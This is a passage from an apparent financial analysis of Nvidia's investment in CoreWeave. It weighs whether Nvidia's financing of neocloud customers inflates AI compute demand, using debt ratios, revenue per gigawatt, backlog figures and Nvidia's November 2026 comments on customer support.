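| Planned spending implied by Intrator's figure | about $100 billion | 2% |
| CoreWeave's forecast capital spending in 2026 | $37 billion to $39 billion | 5.1% to 5.4% |
| CoreWeave's debt on 30 September 2026 | $46.9 billion | 4.3% |
| CoreWeave's shareholders' equity on 30 September 2025 | $3.88 billion | 52% |
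| Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 1.7% |

The 2026 spending forecast and the debt figure come from *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). Intrator's 2% refers to spending over several years, but Nvidia paid everything at once, so its money was a larger share of the first year's budget. CoreWeave still had to find about $18 elsewhere for every dollar from Nvidia to cover its 2026 spending.

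Most of that came from lenders and customers. Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Doubles Revenue to $2.1B as AI Cloud Backlog Nears $100B* reported that CoreWeave arranged an $8.5 billion loan facility in the first quarter, more than four times Nvidia's investment. In the third quarter, CoreWeave raised about $4.2 billion by selling convertible notes, which are bonds that holders can exchange for shares, and closed a $2.6 billion loan.

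CoreWeave's debt grew by roughly $33 billion in the year to September 2026, from the $14.0 billion in its own accounts. *Nvidia invests $2B to help debt-ridden CoreWeave add 5GW of AI compute* gives a higher starting figure of $18.81 billion from the data company PitchBook, perhaps because PitchBook counts some obligations that the $14.0 billion leaves out. From that starting point, debt grew by about $28 billion, still 14 times Nvidia's investment. Intrator has defended both the borrowing and the circular deals, arguing that companies have to "work together" when supply and demand change violently.

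### How new equity can support more debt

A dollar that CoreWeave raises from shareholders can bring in several from lenders, although Huang's argument relies on counting every dollar equally. If a company fails, its shareholders lose their money before its lenders do, so lenders want to see enough shareholders' money in the company to absorb losses first.

A house purchase works in a similar way. If a bank lends up to 80% of a house's price, a buyer with a $20,000 deposit can borrow $80,000 and buy a $100,000 house. A $20,000 gift from a relative would raise the buyer's budget by $100,000, to $200,000, because the bank would then lend $160,000 (assuming that the buyer earns enough to repay the larger loan).

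CoreWeave had $14.0 billion of debt and $3.88 billion of equity at the end of September 2025, or about $3.61 of debt for each dollar of equity. If lenders had been willing to keep to that ratio, Nvidia's money could have supported this much spending:

$2 billion × 3.61 ≈ $7.2 billion of new debt

$7.2 billion + $2 billion = $9.2 billion

That is about 24% of the midpoint of CoreWeave's 2026 spending forecast, so the objection is stronger than Intrator's 2% suggests. But $9.2 billion is closer to an upper estimate than a likely one. Lenders do not follow a fixed ratio, and much of CoreWeave's borrowing depends on customer contracts, so extra equity helps only if the company also has a contract that will repay the loan.

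The January purchase could not have distorted Nvidia's total sales by much, even on generous assumptions. Assuming, for illustration, that CoreWeave spent 60% of the $9.2 billion on Nvidia hardware, Nvidia would have gained about $5.5 billion in sales. Its data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026.

### The other companies Nvidia has funded

Critics have a better case when they consider Nvidia's investments together. Nvidia's holdings in other companies reached $99 billion in July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year earlier, according to *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* (Dina, 2026). Many of those companies buy its chips. Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and $2 billion into Nebius, a competitor of CoreWeave, in March. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, has called the arrangement a flywheel. The investor Michael Burry has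 called it overreaching.

The $99 billion is a market value, not the amount Nvidia paid. It includes $30 billion of Intel shares that cost Nvidia $5 billion, and Intel is not mainly a buyer of Nvidia's chips. A better measure of the money going out is the more than $40 billion that Nvidia committed to financing deals from January to early September 2026. That is still more than a third of one quarter's revenue.

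The leading AI developers and cloud companies like CoreWeave bought $47.5 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the quarter to October, or 44.1% of the total, according to *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026). Nvidia depends on these customers for much of its data-centre revenue, but the figure doesn't show how much of their spending Nvidia financed, since they also have revenue, loans and other investors.

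Tunguz also gives a commercial reason for the investments unrelated to inflating sales. The largest cloud companies, which bought the other $60.1 billion, are designing their own chips to replace Nvidia's. He says neoclouds and AI developers are not designing their own, but need Nvidia's financial support. By funding them, Nvidia keeps buyers that depend less on its potential rivals. This would explain the CoreWeave purchase even if demand for computing were genuine.

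### What would show that demand was distorted

If Nvidia's money had led CoreWeave to build more capacity than customers wanted, the clearest sign would be idle machines. In August 2026 Intrator said that near-term capacity was "effectively sold out", Fortune reported. This is weaker evidence against the objection than it seems, because CoreWeave could also be sold out if Nvidia had taken the leftover capacity.

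Revenue offers a rough check. If machines were standing idle, revenue should grow more slowly than the power in use. CoreWeave's active power rose from about 850 megawatts at the end of 2025 to about 1 gigawatt in March, then to 1.5 gigawatts in June, as The Energy Mag reported. Dividing each quarter's revenue by the average of the power at its start and end gives:

January to March: $2.08 billion ÷ 0.93 gigawatts ≈ $2.2 billion per gigawatt

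April to June: $2.58 billion ÷ 1.25 gigawatts ≈ $2.1 billion per gigawatt

The small fall probably reflects the delay between switching on a site and charging customers for it, since CoreWeave added nearly 500 megawatts in the second quarter. Revenue rose another 42% in the third quarter, to $3.66 billion, as one would expect if customers had begun paying for the new sites. A fall lasting several quarters would be more worrying.

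A second sign would be heavy use of the $6.3 billion order, measured by how much Nvidia pays CoreWeave each year for capacity no one else wanted. A rise in Nvidia's total payments would not be enough by itself, because Nvidia also rents computing power for its own work. CoreWeave's next proxy statement, due in spring 2027, should help clarify these amounts.

CoreWeave's customers might also be paying with Nvidia's money. OpenAI has committed up to about $22.4 billion to CoreWeave, and Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI. Some of that money, possibly far more than $2 billion, could therefore go from Nvidia to OpenAI, then to CoreWeave, and back to Nvidia for chips. But Nvidia provided only about 27% of the $110 billion that OpenAI raised in that funding round, and OpenAI has many other bills to pay.

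The published contracts suggest that Nvidia-backed customers are important to CoreWeave but are not its main source of business. Meta, which earns its own money from advertising, added a $21 billion commitment in early 2026 to an earlier one of up to $14.2 billion. Its total of up to about $35 billion is well above OpenAI's $22.4 billion. OpenAI's full commitment would be about 17% of the $132.5 billion backlog that CoreWeave reported for the end of September 2026, and less if CoreWeave has already delivered part of it. The combined share of Nvidia-backed customers is higher because Anthropic, in which Nvidia has also invested, signed a multi-year contract, whose value Converge Digest does not give.

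CoreWeave has warned about relying on a few customers that might not pay. In a passage reproduced by *Primary documents*, an unofficial page that quotes from the company's filings, CoreWeave discusses private companies with a higher risk of insolvency and uses OpenAI's first contract, worth up to $11.9 billion, as its example. If such a customer could pay only while Nvidia and others kept investing in it, CoreWeave's backlog would overstate lasting demand.

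### CoreWeave's results and plans in November 2026

CoreWeave's third-quarter results, published on 10 November, show strong sales and a continuing need for outside money. They also weaken the argument that Nvidia's support is minor.

| | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,365 million | $3,660 million |
| Operating income | $52 million | $207 million |
| Interest expense | about $310 million | $846 million |
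| Net loss | $110 million | $709 million |
| Backlog at end of quarter | $55.6 billion | $132.5 billion |

Interest took about 23% of CoreWeave's revenue in both quarters, so by this measure growth had not made its debt easier to carry. At the latest quarter's pace, $2 billion would cover about seven months of interest.

Borrowing had also become harder. Yields on some CoreWeave bonds had recently passed 16%, according to *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026). CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said the parent company did not intend to sell more unsecured debt (debt not backed by specific assets) at such yields through 2027. Instead, CoreWeave planned a loan backed by customer contracts, with an expected yield of 7% to 7.5%. It also expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months, Dina reported.

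In January, Intrator presented Nvidia's cash as about 2% of the money CoreWeave needed. Ten months later, he told analysts that most of the money it needs in 2027 would come from customer prepayments and from hardware partners such as Nvidia. He may have meant longer payment terms or guarantees rather than more share purchases, but any of these would make CoreWeave's chip purchases more dependent on Nvidia's support. Prepayments, by contrast, are good evidence that customers want the capacity, unless Nvidia funded those too.

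### Nvidia's statement on financing its customers

Kress became Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned in November. On 17 November, a week after CoreWeave's results, she said that Nvidia would "continue to be disciplined and selective in our support" of neoclouds, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's stock pops* (2026). She added that Nvidia would look hard at which companies to help because much had changed over the quarter.

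In written remarks, Kress said that neoclouds and AI developers were seeing extraordinary demand, but that many were growing faster than their finances could support. She thereby conceded part of the critics' case. Demand for computing power may be real while the companies that supply it cannot afford to build it without help, and Nvidia's sales depend on both the demand and the suppliers' ability to build.

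박 reported that Nvidia's commitments to neoclouds fell from $36 billion to $32 billion during the quarter, while its maximum exposure under financial guarantees rose from $108.5 billion to $118 billion, so Nvidia had not withdrawn its support overall. Most of the exposure probably comes from the guarantee for the Ohio data centres that OpenAI will use. If Nvidia counts that guarantee at its $105 billion cap, its exposure for all other customers, including CoreWeave, is about $13 billion.

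Nvidia's commitments to neoclouds take effect only once a company has secured financing for its equipment and put the data centre into operation, and Nvidia can reduce or cancel some of them. These conditions make Nvidia less likely to pay for equipment that isn't running, but they also mean that CoreWeave cannot count on the full amount if its own financing falls through. CoreWeave's shares rose 9% in late trading after Kress spoke, and Nebius's rose 11%, apparently because investors had feared a sharper cutback.
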